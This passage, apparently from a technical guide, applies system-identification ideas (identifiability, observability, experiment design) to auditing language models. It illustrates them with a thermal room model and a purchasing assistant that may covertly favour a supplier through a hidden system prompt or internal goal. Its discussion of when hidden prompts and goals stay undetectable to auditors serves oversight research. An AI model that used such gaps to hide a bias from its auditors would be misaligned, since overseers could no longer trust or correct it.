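A parameter that hardly affects the output produces a row of nearly zero entries in F, and parameters whose effects on the output are proportional produce proportional rows. The inverse of F gives a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. In the one-hour experiment, with twelve readings and errors of 0.1 °C, the standard error of b is at least about 8 kilowatts per degree even if the other parameters are known, although b is only 0.2. If the gain is unknown, F has no inverse, because raising all five parameters by one per cent leaves every reading unchanged.

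The matrix uses only the slopes at one set of parameter values, so it can miss what happens further away. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues proposed exploring more widely with the profile likelihood in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (2009). The modeller fixes one parameter at a trial value, refits all the others and records the misfit, χ², which is the sum of squared residuals, each divided by its measurement error before squaring. Repeating this for many trial values gives a curve. If the curve is flat, the parameter is structurally unidentifiable, because the others can always compensate. If it has a minimum but stays below a statistical threshold in one direction, the data do not limit the parameter in that direction. If it crosses the threshold on both sides, the crossings give a confidence interval.

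Raue and colleagues applied the method to a model of how a protein called STAT carries signals into a cell's nucleus. The model had seven parameters, and the data consisted of two protein measurements in arbitrary units. Four parameters had flat profiles because the data included no absolute concentration. A fifth, the rate at which the protein enters the nucleus, had a lower limit but no upper one. The usual approximation from the curvature at the best fit wrongly gave this rate a finite upper limit of about 1.4 (10^0.15). Measuring one absolute concentration would make all four parameters with flat profiles structurally identifiable, though in a simulated follow-up one of them was still practically non-identifiable.

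Similar problems occur in real buildings. Brastein, Sharma and Skeie, in *Sensor placement and parameter identifiability in grey-box models of building thermal behaviour*, fitted a model with two temperatures and five parameters to a test building in Norway. Even with sensors on the wall surfaces as well as in the air, the data set no upper limit on the thermal resistance of the outer walls. A sensor on the poorly insulated south wall constrained several parameters better than one on the north wall, because the south wall's temperature varied more.

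### Sloppy models

A model can make good predictions even when its parameters are poorly determined. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes a model of cell signalling with 48 parameters, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter's 95 per cent confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50. The fitted model still predicted a narrow range for a protein's activity when one branch of the signalling network was blocked.

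The eigenvalues of the information matrix explain this. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds to one combination of parameters. The data constrain the combinations with large eigenvalues, called stiff, and hardly constrain those with small ones, called sloppy. A prediction has little uncertainty if it depends mainly on stiff combinations. In all but one of the 17 biological models that Gutenkunst and colleagues examined, the largest eigenvalue was over a million times the smallest. A combination's uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so in those models the sloppiest combination was over a thousand times as uncertain as the stiffest.

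Measuring parameters one by one was an inefficient way to improve the prediction. The prediction depended on 24 of the 48 parameters, and the team would have had to measure all 24 to within about 25 per cent to make it narrow enough to be useful. In a simulation, they gave 23 of these parameters precise values and left the last uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Every parameter was then better known than after the original fit, but the prediction became too vague to use. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore learn more by testing behaviour closely related to the audit question than by measuring individual components precisely.

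### When behaviour determines a network's weights

For some small neural networks, mathematicians have proved that behaviour determines the weights almost completely. Consider a network with one hidden layer and the output

y = c_0 + Σ_j c_j tanh(w_j · x + d_j)

Renumbering the hidden neurons does not change the sum. Reversing the signs of w_j, d_j and c_j together does not change it either, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only ambiguities if the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden neurons produces the same outputs. A minimal network with three hidden neurons therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent sets of weights, so the weights are locally identifiable.

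In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag extended the idea to recurrent networks, whose internal state changes over time. They proved that, for almost all weights and a broad class of activation functions, two such networks with identical input-output behaviour have the same number of neurons and the same weights, again up to order and sign.

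A large language model tested from outside does not meet these conditions. The theorems require the outputs to match across a continuous range of inputs, but an auditor tests a finite number of prompts. Two models can match on every tested prompt and still differ on others. The theorems also assume exact outputs, but rounding and sampling make them inexact.

Minimality is also doubtful, because pruning studies have removed many weights from trained networks with little loss of performance. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. If the outgoing weights are merely tiny, the incoming weights are non-identifiable in practice.

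A language model's architecture adds further ambiguities. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, multiplies its input by a matrix V and later multiplies the result by another matrix O. In the usual design, replacing V with VM and O with M⁻¹O leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix M, so even perfect data could not determine V and O separately. For a similar reason, output scores determine a model's last layer only up to a rotation or other change of coordinates, as a later section explains.

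### Many explanations for one network

An auditor who has all the weights may still want to know which algorithm the network carries out. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability often search for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces some behaviour by itself, and then try to interpret each part of it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria select a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", so they could ask which logical steps theirs used. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

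Researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations, in which its neurons acted as different logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be carried out. To test a match, they altered an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

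As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one either. But XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong interpretation can easily pass the test. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. A more demanding behaviour may therefore rule out more interpretations, though the experiment gives no reason to expect that only one would remain.

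Three studies from 2026 looked for similar ambiguity in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate name. This made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

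Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, while the others needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so there may be other such subsets elsewhere in the network.

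Differences between circuits need not mean that the model computes in different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models always had to copy an earlier token, but the researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections. However, connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in every model but the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two different rules. The results suggest that the search procedure often picks one of several interchangeable sets of connections.

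The search method also affects the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two common methods to six tasks in five models. They measured the overlap between circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For the same task, circuits from the two methods had an overlap of 0.23 when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and 0.16 when they were single neurons. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Both methods only estimate how much each part matters, so some of the disagreement may be error rather than ambiguity, and an auditor who has used only one method cannot tell the two apart.

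### When a shared answer is enough

An audit may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that one could judge explanations by whether they help people predict or control a network, and that several could pass this test. An auditor could then report any quantity that has the same value in every explanation that fits the data, even if those explanations differ in every other way.

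The draughty room shows when this works. In steady weather, the heater data fit a family of rooms with g anywhere from 0 to 0.167. Every room in the family warms by 6 degrees per kilowatt, so the engineer can report that figure without knowing how much heat escapes through the window. The wall temperature differs between these rooms, and with 3 kilowatts of heating and 0 °C outside it could be anywhere from 15 to 18 °C. The effect of sealing the window also differs. It would change nothing in the original room, but in the draughty room with g = 0.1 it would raise the warming from 6 to 15 degrees per kilowatt.

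Whyte describes a medical case of the same kind. Two sets of parameters fit a patient's past cancer cell counts equally well, but gave very different forecasts when the patient's exposure to carcinogens was reduced. If two sets of parameters fit past data equally well, that is therefore only weak evidence that they will predict the same result from an intervention, unless the data include similar interventions.

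For the purchasing assistant in the previous section, the preference for Arden, averaged over the 400 tested requests, is a shared quantity. The auditor calculates it from the logits, so any explanation that reproduces the logits must give the same figure. If some of the explanations that fit include an internal goal of promoting Arden and others do not, then whether the assistant has that goal is not shared. Even if the auditor finds a circuit that produces the preference, disabling it might not remove the preference, because another set of neurons might produce it too.

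An auditor can adapt the profile likelihood to check whether all the explanations that fit the data well agree on a quantity. The auditor fixes the quantity itself at a trial value, refits everything else and sees whether the fit becomes clearly worse. If very different values fit equally well, the data do not determine the quantity. Comparing a few good explanations is a weaker check, because the search may have missed one that disagrees.

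Even a thorough check covers only the explanations that the assumed structure allows. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that details the modeller could safely leave out before can matter in new experiments, and the model then fits badly. For example, if a hidden system prompt affected only requests above a certain price, every explanation fitted to cheaper requests could imply the same preference for the assistant and still be wrong about expensive ones.

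## Checking whether the hidden state can be recovered

An engineer who knew every parameter of the room would still not know the wall temperature, which changes from hour to hour and has no sensor. The engineer could work it out from the heater power, the outdoor temperature and the air thermometer if the system is observable, meaning that its inputs and outputs over some period uniquely determine its starting state. Rudolf Kalman introduced observability for linear systems around 1960, and his test for it needs only the model's equations and parameters.

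### The rank test on the room

The engineer knows the heater power and the outdoor temperature, so they can calculate and subtract the contribution of both to the readings. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, uses this step to reduce the problem to a system without inputs, dx/dt = Ax with output y = Cx. For the room, x is (Ti, Tw), C is (1, 0), and the rows of A are (−a/Ci, a/Ci) and (a/Cw, −(a + b)/Cw).

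The thermometer reading gives Cx, and its rate of change gives CAx. Stacking C on top of CA produces the observability matrix, whose rows are

(1, 0)

(−a/Ci, a/Ci)

The two unknown temperatures can be recovered if this matrix has rank 2, meaning neither row is a multiple of the other. This is true exactly when a is not zero. For a state with n quantities, the matrix needs n rows, from C to CAⁿ⁻¹. Further rows add no information, so if the first n leave part of the state undetermined, a longer recording will not help.

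The first energy balance shows how the recovery works. Rearranged, it reads

Tw = Ti + (Ci dTi/dt − Φ)/a

In the cold-wall case from the first section, the air is at 18 °C and cooling at 5 °C an hour with the heater at 3 kilowatts. The wall temperature is therefore 18 + (−5 − 3)/1, or 10 °C.

If a were zero, the engineer could learn nothing about the wall from the thermometer. The wall would still drift towards the outdoor temperature with a time constant of 15 hours (Cw/b), so after a few days the engineer could predict its temperature from the weather alone. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems Lecture 2 Observability*, calls a system detectable if the part of its state that cannot be determined from the outputs dies away in this way.

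The timing of measurements can also affect whether the hidden state can be recovered. If someone measures the position of a swinging pendulum exactly once every half-period, the position just changes sign each time, whatever the speed, so they cannot recover the speed.

### Observable in principle, lost in noise

Suppose thick insulation lining the wall reduces a from 1 to 0.01. The rank is still 2, but the formula for Tw now multiplies every error in the bracket by 100. Two readings five minutes apart, each with an error of 0.1 °C, give the air's rate of change to within about 1.7 °C an hour. The error in the wall temperature is then roughly 1.7 °C in the original room and 170 °C in the insulated one.

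More readings reduce the error, and the observability Gramian measures by how much. For k readings it is

Q = Σ (Fⁱ)ᵀ CᵀC Fⁱ, with i running from 0 to k − 1

where F is the matrix that advances the state by one time step. If two starting states differ by z, the quantity zᵀQz is the sum of the squared differences between their readings. With independent errors of standard deviation σ, Q/σ² is the Fisher information matrix of the previous section, with the starting state in place of the parameters.

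If the wall starts 1 °C warmer, the squared changes in twelve readings taken five minutes apart add up to 1.43 in the original room but only 0.0003 in the insulated one. The squared measurement errors in those readings add up to about 0.12. Inverting the Gramian gives a standard error for the starting wall temperature of 0.13 °C in the original room and about 10 °C in the insulated one, which is too large for most purposes.

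Recording for a day or more would reduce the effect of thermometer noise, but not of mistakes in the model. In the insulated room, a 100-watt lamp left out of the model heats the air as much as a wall 10 °C warmer would. In the original room, the lamp has the same effect as a wall only 0.1 °C warmer.

### Why the nonlinear test does not work on tokens

Hermann and Krener extended the rank test to nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (1977). The engineer repeatedly differentiates the output with respect to time, for every constant input, and calculates how a small change in the state would change each derivative. If the matrix of these sensitivities has as many linearly independent rows as the state has dimensions, the outputs distinguish the state from nearby states. For a linear system, the calculation reduces to Kalman's test.

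The conclusion holds only locally. In one of their examples, the state is a position x on a line and the sensors measure cos x and sin x. The test succeeds at every x, but the sensors cannot distinguish x from x + 2π. In a nonlinear system, whether the state can be recovered can also depend on the input. In an example from Glad, a sensor measures x1, which changes at the rate x2·u. If the input u is zero, the measurements don't depend on x2. This is one reason to choose test inputs carefully.

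The test requires a continuous state space and functions that can be differentiated as often as necessary. Tokens are discrete, so they don't meet these requirements. Activations are continuous, so the idea may still be useful to an auditor who is allowed to alter them. In *Measures of unobservability*, Krener and Ide (2009) proposed measures of how observable a system is that require only the ability to simulate it. An auditor could similarly change an activation slightly, run the rest of the model and measure how much the output changes.

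Some language models do have the kind of state Kalman had in mind. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each token updates a recurrent hidden state, and a matrix C determines how that state contributes to the output. Nosrati and colleagues describe a sparse version of Mamba whose matrices have a standard form that makes observability explicit. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses a calculation similar to a Gramian to score each token's influence on all later outputs.

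### The conversation as a state

For transformers, Tian Yu Liu, Stefano Soatto and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, to their knowledge the first study of observability in language models. They define the state as a sliding window of the last c tokens. At each step the oldest token drops out, the others move up one place, and the model's new token takes the last place:

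x_i(t+1) = x_{i+1}(t) for i < c

x_c(t+1) = π(φ(x(t)))

Here φ computes the logits and π chooses a token from them.

Their first theorem is that someone who sees the generated tokens knows the last t entries of the window after t steps, and all of it after c steps. The proof takes a few lines because the generated tokens are the entries. The observer does not need the weights. If the opening prompt is also visible, the observer knows the whole state from the start.

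If the opening prompt is not visible, the observer may never learn it, even after it has left the context window. The paper therefore calls the model reconstructible, meaning that the observer can work out its current state but perhaps not its initial one. Dahleh and colleagues draw the same distinction for linear systems in discrete time, which can lose all trace of part of their starting state. Context windows now often hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so an auditor can rarely wait for a hidden prompt to drop out.

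A system prompt normally stays in place. Liu and colleagues model it as an extra slot, hidden from the user, at the front of the context window. They tested how often different hidden contents produce the same text in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, which were already modest models in 2024. They combined 100 one-token system prompts with user prompts taken from film-review sentences, and generated up to 100 tokens, always using the most likely next token. They also tried hidden vectors that correspond to no token, and a simple memory that feeds the model's last output scores back into the hidden slot. The table gives the largest share of hidden alternatives that produced exactly the same text.

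| Hidden content | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token system prompt | 35% | 20% |
| Vector that matches no token | 70% | 15% |
| Memory of the previous step | 80% | 30% |

In the memory test, the observer knew the memory's starting content. The only unknown was how many tokens the memory kept, a setting with 20 possible values. Even so, most of these values could give the same text in GPT-2.

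The choice of user prompt made a large difference. The researchers used gradient descent to search for a prompt that would make GPT-2's next-token probabilities differ as much as possible between system prompts. With 1,000 one-token system prompts, the largest group that produced identical text shrank to roughly ten, about 1 per cent of the total. The optimized prompt also worked well for hidden vectors but less well for the memory models. It was a vector, though, so a user who can only type text could not have sent it. The team also showed that a hidden prompt can leave the start of an answer unchanged and alter only what follows.

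These percentages show that even 100 tokens of text can fail to reveal a hidden input. They are not estimates for current systems, whose hidden prompts are usually much longer than one token.

Counting identical texts is also a coarse measure, since two hidden states may produce different texts that are almost equally likely under either. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses a finer one. A hidden variable with eight possible values steers a model as it writes, and an ideal observer knows both how the variable changes and how each value affects the probability of every token. After each token x, the observer updates the probability of value j in proportion to

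Σ_i b_i T_ij P_j(x)

where b_i is the previous probability of value i, T_ij is the chance that i changes to j, and P_j(x) is the probability of the token under j. If this observer remains uncertain, an auditor who knows less and sees the same text cannot do better.

### Different prompts leave different activations

Two hidden prompts that lead to the same text can still produce different activations inside the model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts within the model's context length produce different activations at the last token. This makes the function from prompts to activations injective, meaning that it never gives the same result for two different inputs. The theorem covers standard transformer language models with smooth components, random initial weights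 and a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

The researchers treat the squared distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, where random weights have no chance of landing. The researchers rule out the first case by describing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. They then show that gradient descent does not move the weights into the measure-zero set. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same input vector.

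In a test with 100,000 prompts from four datasets, the team compared about 5 billion pairs in each of several models and found no collisions. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which by their count gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. These samples are large but cover a negligible fraction of all possible prompts, so the general claim rests on the theorem.

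The team also recovered prompts from activations. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an algorithm can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then move on to the second. The algorithm recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. In theory, the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but the team left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently.

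A unique answer can still be hard to find. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens, they recovered 97.5 per cent. They could usually tell when the search had failed, because a wrong token did not reproduce the activation.

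Rounding has much the same effect here as noise in the insulated room. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. It found no collisions at ordinary precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. As prompts grew longer, the least distinct ones also moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the model without merging nearby activations.

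Von Strauss gives a simple condition for safe rounding. If the two closest activations are a distance m apart and each has d entries, rounding in steps smaller than m/√d cannot merge them. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per activation, so the step would have to be below about 0.01 to meet this condition for the closest pair in its last layer. Coarser rounding may also be safe, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

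*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from activations to next-token probabilities. Exact probabilities would then distinguish any two hidden system prompts, including those that produced identical text in the 2024 experiments. Rounding again limits this in practice. To recover a prompt, an auditor would also need either the weights, to calculate the probabilities each candidate prompt should give, or a separate model trained to guess prompts from probabilities, which usually recovers the prompt only approximately.

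### Recovering a state without knowing its meaning

None of these results solves the problem from the first section, that an auditor may not know what an activation represents. The problem remains even if the auditor can see every token in the window.

The rank test has the same limitation. Glad shows that a change of coordinates does not alter the rank, so the test gives the same answer whether the room's second number is the wall temperature or the difference between the wall and air temperatures. The engineer needs the energy balances to know which one it is.

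Injectivity makes some evidence from activations weaker than it looks. If an activation identifies the whole prompt, it contains, in some form, every fact that can be worked out from the prompt. A sufficiently flexible classifier could extract such a fact even if the model never uses it, so a probe's success does not show that the information matters to the model. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), the open problem is how the recoverable information relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

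Patterns in activations can also be attributed to the wrong mechanism. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined models that reason in vectors instead of words. Patterns that earlier work had attributed to this reasoning also appeared in comparable models without the mechanism, and even in untrained ones. The paper argues for measuring how much an internal state influences the answer, which requires changing the state as well as observing it.

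### The state of a deployed system

The theorem about the token window assumes that the observer sees every token and that nothing else affects the next token. Many deployed systems violate both assumptions. A state includes, by definition, anything that can make two systems respond differently to the same future inputs.

| Part of the state | Why the conversation may not reveal it | What would reveal it |
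|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider inserts it out of view | The exact text, for every version in use |
| Reasoning in words | The user sees a summary or nothing | The raw chain of thought |
| Reasoning in vectors | It never becomes text | The vectors themselves |
| Memory | It comes from earlier conversations | A copy of the stored notes before each test |
| Tools | Files, databases and web pages change | A log of every request and result |

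Reasoning in words is the simplest case. The reasoning tokens are part of the window, so the theorem applies again if the auditor receives all of them. A summary is not enough, because many different chains of thought could have the same summary.

Models that reason in vectors are a harder case. Liu and colleagues' second theorem states that some models that feed vectors instead of tokens back into themselves have outputs that determine neither the initial nor the current state. Other such models may still be observable, but the injectivity theorem does not cover them because it assumes finitely many possible prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the similar point that language models are invertible when their inputs are restricted to real text but not when the inputs can be arbitrary.

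Memory can make an experiment harder to repeat. If a system saves notes about a user and inserts them into later conversations, two tests that send the same message may start from different states. The auditor can use a new account for each test or restore the same notes every time. An agent that writes files and reads them later also has memory, even if its provider does not call it that.

Without such storage, some models seem to carry little from one turn to the next except the text. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to choose one of several options without revealing it, then answer yes-or-no guesses about it. If a model had made a choice, its probabilities of answering "yes" would add up to 1 across all the options. They did not, even for the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The result may not hold for newer models, or for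 systems that preserve hidden reasoning between turns.

When a model uses tools, part of the state is outside the provider's computers. If the purchasing assistant looks up prices before it recommends a supplier, a discount at Arden can change its answer even though the model is the same. With a log of the lookups, the auditor could distinguish the effect of a price change from that of a model change, or replay the same prices in every test.

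The auditor's list for the assistant also included the unchecked claim that the test server adds no system prompt. Injectivity suggests a way to check it. Someone with the assistant's weights could run a request with no text in front of it and compare the activations at layers 20 and 40 with the server's. If they agreed to within rounding, the server had almost certainly added no text. The auditor has only the base model's weights, and fine-tuning changes the activations, so the firm would have to run the comparison while the auditor watches. The firm would also have to run a separate comparison on the version that customers use.

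## Choosing test inputs that reveal the behaviour in question

The identifiability and observability checks show what an engineer could learn from measurements if the inputs varied enough. Suppose a thermostat has held the heated room at 18 °C for several days, with a steady 0 °C outside. The air and wall temperatures are constant, so dTi/dt and dTw/dt are zero and the heat-capacity terms drop out of both energy balances. The engineer reads a heater power of 3 kilowatts and learns that the room warms by 6 degrees per kilowatt. Any values of Ci and Cw would give the same readings, so another month of recording under these conditions would not help determine them.

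### Switching the heater on and off

The usual test of a house's thermal performance kept the indoor temperature constant, which gives no information about heat capacity unless sunshine overheats the house. *A Dynamic Test Method for the Thermal Performance of Small Houses*, by Nielsen and Nielsen, describes a different test, run in a low-energy test house in Denmark in 1983. The heaters followed a pseudo-random binary sequence, a fixed on-off schedule that looks random and has little correlation with the weather. They could switch once an hour, and the schedule repeated after 63 hours.

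From 63 hours of readings, the researchers estimated heat capacities of 4.0 kilowatt-hours per degree for a room with added concrete and 1.5 for a lighter room. The estimates also depended on the equations, and were 2.3 and 1.0 before the researchers added a term for the quick temperature jump after each switch. They also had difficulty fitting a model with a second, hidden temperature, like the one in our room. They thought this might be because too few readings contained information about the heat capacity of the air.

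Bacher and Madsen (2010), in *Experiments and Data for Building Energy Performance Analysis*, combined fast and slow switching of heaters. In a 21-hour sequence, the heaters stayed on or off for between 20 minutes and 2 hours at a time. They repeated this sequence and then ran a 108-hour sequence in which each on or off period lasted at least 3.5 hours.

Fast and slow heating cycles are both useful in the room example. Suppose the heater power rises and falls smoothly by 1 kilowatt around its average. On a five-day cycle, adding 0.1 kilowatt-hours per degree to the air's heat capacity changes the air temperature by up to 0.09 °C, and adding the same amount to the wall's changes it by up to 0.06 °C. The two changes follow almost the same course over time, so the engineer can hardly tell them apart. On a two-hour cycle, the change is up to 0.03 °C for the air's heat capacity but only 0.0003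 °C for the wall's, because the wall barely warms before the heater turns down again. The engineer can therefore estimate the air's heat capacity, Ci, from the fast cycle and then the wall's, Cw, from the slow one.

### A rank condition on the input

Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough, and *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) gives the standard definition. Write the heater settings u(0) to u(T−1) in k rows, each starting one step later than the row above:

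u(0), u(1), …, u(T−k)

u(1), u(2), …, u(T−k+1)

…

u(k−1), u(k), …, u(T−1)

The input is persistently exciting of order k if this matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A constant input makes all the rows identical, so its order is 1.

The order an experiment needs depends on the system. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) summarises the main result, Willems' fundamental lemma. If a linear system has n quantities in its state and the input can influence all of them, an input of order L + n guarantees that the data determine every possible response of L steps, whatever the starting state. An input of order less than L always fails, and orders in between generally fail for some starting states. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) shows a related result, that an input of order n is both necessary and sufficient to make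 the recorded states linearly independent in every such system.

Our room has two temperatures, so n is 2, and its equations connect three successive thermometer readings, so L is 3. The heater schedule therefore needs order 5, which takes at least nine steps. Four steps off, one on and four off would satisfy the rank condition, but that condition guarantees an answer only with perfect measurements. Heating at 3 kilowatts for five minutes warms the air by only about a quarter of a degree, so with thermometer errors of 0.1 °C the engineer would learn very little.

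A narrower question can require less excitation. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023) calls data informative for a property if every system that fits the data has that property. By this definition, the constant-temperature test is informative about the warming per kilowatt but not about the heat capacities. Likewise, an auditor's test inputs are sufficient if every model that fits the results gives the same answer to the audit question.

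### Getting more information from each test

Engineers use the Fisher information matrix from the identifiability check to compare inputs that pass the rank test. *Online greedy identification of linear dynamical systems* (2022) describes how classical experiment design calculates a single number from this matrix's eigenvalues and chooses the experiment that maximizes that number. Maximizing the determinant shrinks the overall region of uncertainty, while maximizing the smallest eigenvalue improves the estimate of the worst-determined combination of parameters.

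Larger inputs also help. In *Input Design for System Identification via Convex Relaxation* (2010), the information about the system is a quadratic function of the input, so doubling the swings in heater power halves the standard errors, as long as the room still behaves linearly. For linear systems without feedback, the information depends only on the input's spectrum, meaning how its power divides among fast and slow variations. *D-Optimal Input Design for Nonlinear FIR-type Systems* (2017) explains that for nonlinear systems it also depends on other features of the input, such as how often it takes extreme values.

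The best input often depends on the parameters the engineer is trying to estimate. In adaptive design, the engineer runs a short experiment, makes a rough estimate, chooses the next input as if that estimate were right, and repeats.

Adaptive design can greatly reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. Suppose the purchasing assistant favours Arden only on orders above some unknown price between 0 and 100,000 dollars. If each test shows clearly whether the preference is present, the auditor can start at 50,000 dollars and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests locate the threshold to within about 100 dollars, which would take about 1,000 evenly spaced tests. This reduction depends on there being a single threshold.

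### Data gathered under feedback

Engineers cannot always choose the input freely, because many systems run under automatic control. Suppose a thermostat raises the heater power by 0.5 kilowatts for every degree that the air cools, and someone occasionally opens a window without recording it. The draught cools the room, and the thermostat responds by raising the power. An engineer who plots settled temperatures against heater power would conclude that each extra kilowatt cools the room by 2 degrees, when it actually warms the room by 6. The slope reflects the thermostat's settings, and more data of the same kind would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

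In one exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), a common method applied to 10,000 measurements finds a peak in the system's response that the true system does not have, with low estimated uncertainty. A method that fits one-step predictions can still work if the input varies enough and the model also describes the disturbances correctly. According to lecture material from Linköping University, the squared bias at each frequency is the product of three factors: the noise relative to the input, the share of the input that the noise causes through feedback, and the squared error in the noise model. The bias is small if any of these is close to zero and the others are moderate.

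The exercises also include a two-stage remedy. The engineer varies the thermostat's set point on a schedule, estimates how much of the heater power is due to those changes, and uses only that part to explain the temperature. In our example, a set-point change that initially adds 1 kilowatt adds only 0.25 kilowatts once the air has warmed by 1.5 degrees. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 gives the correct 6 degrees per kilowatt.

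A long conversation with a language model also contains feedback, because each answer becomes part of the next input and usually influences what the user writes. Suppose that, in the logs, the assistant recommends Arden more often after delivery times have come up. Mentioning delivery times may cause the recommendation, or the assistant may bring them up when it is already likely to recommend Arden. To find out which, the auditor can write the earlier turns, including the assistant's, and add or remove the mention at random, which serves the same purpose as the schedule of set points.

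Scripted turns can miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation. One test model in *AuditBench*, a benchmark for auditing methods (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An auditor therefore also needs some free-running conversations.

Feedback also magnifies errors in a simplified model. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) gives the example of a system that adds a constant C at every step and a model that omits it. The model's error stays at C if it predicts each step from the real previous output, but reaches Ct after t steps if it predicts from its own previous outputs. An auditor's simplified model of an assistant could similarly predict each next reply well from real transcripts but go badly wrong when it simulates a whole conversation.

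### Why no prompt excites everything

In a linear system, the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses, so a short, well-chosen series of inputs can reveal how the system will respond to any other. Language models are not linear, so the answers to two prompts do not determine the answer to a prompt that combines them.

Schoukens and Ljung compare a linear system to a flat surface, which a few points determine, and a nonlinear one to a curved surface, whose shape outside the sampled region can't be learned from the data. They warn that test inputs must cover the full range of sizes and frequencies, but that even then some combinations may be missing. In one example, engineers fitted models of a diesel engine's fuel system to two different ten-minute test signals. A model fitted to the less varied signal made large errors in conditions that the signal had not covered.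 A different type of model fitted to the same data did better, so the effect of a gap in the data also depends on the assumed structure of the model.

When a model is too simple, the choice of inputs affects the estimates even without noise. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) fits a straight line through the origin to the curve y = arctan(u). Inputs of ±0.5 give a slope of 0.93, while inputs of ±2 give 0.55. An average preference for Arden similarly depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the auditor should report that mix with the average.

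An auditor cannot test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. Random strings of tokens would sample these evenly, but almost none would resemble a request that a customer might send. The auditor therefore has to choose a distribution of prompts, and any statistical conclusion applies to that distribution.

### How many tests a rare behaviour needs

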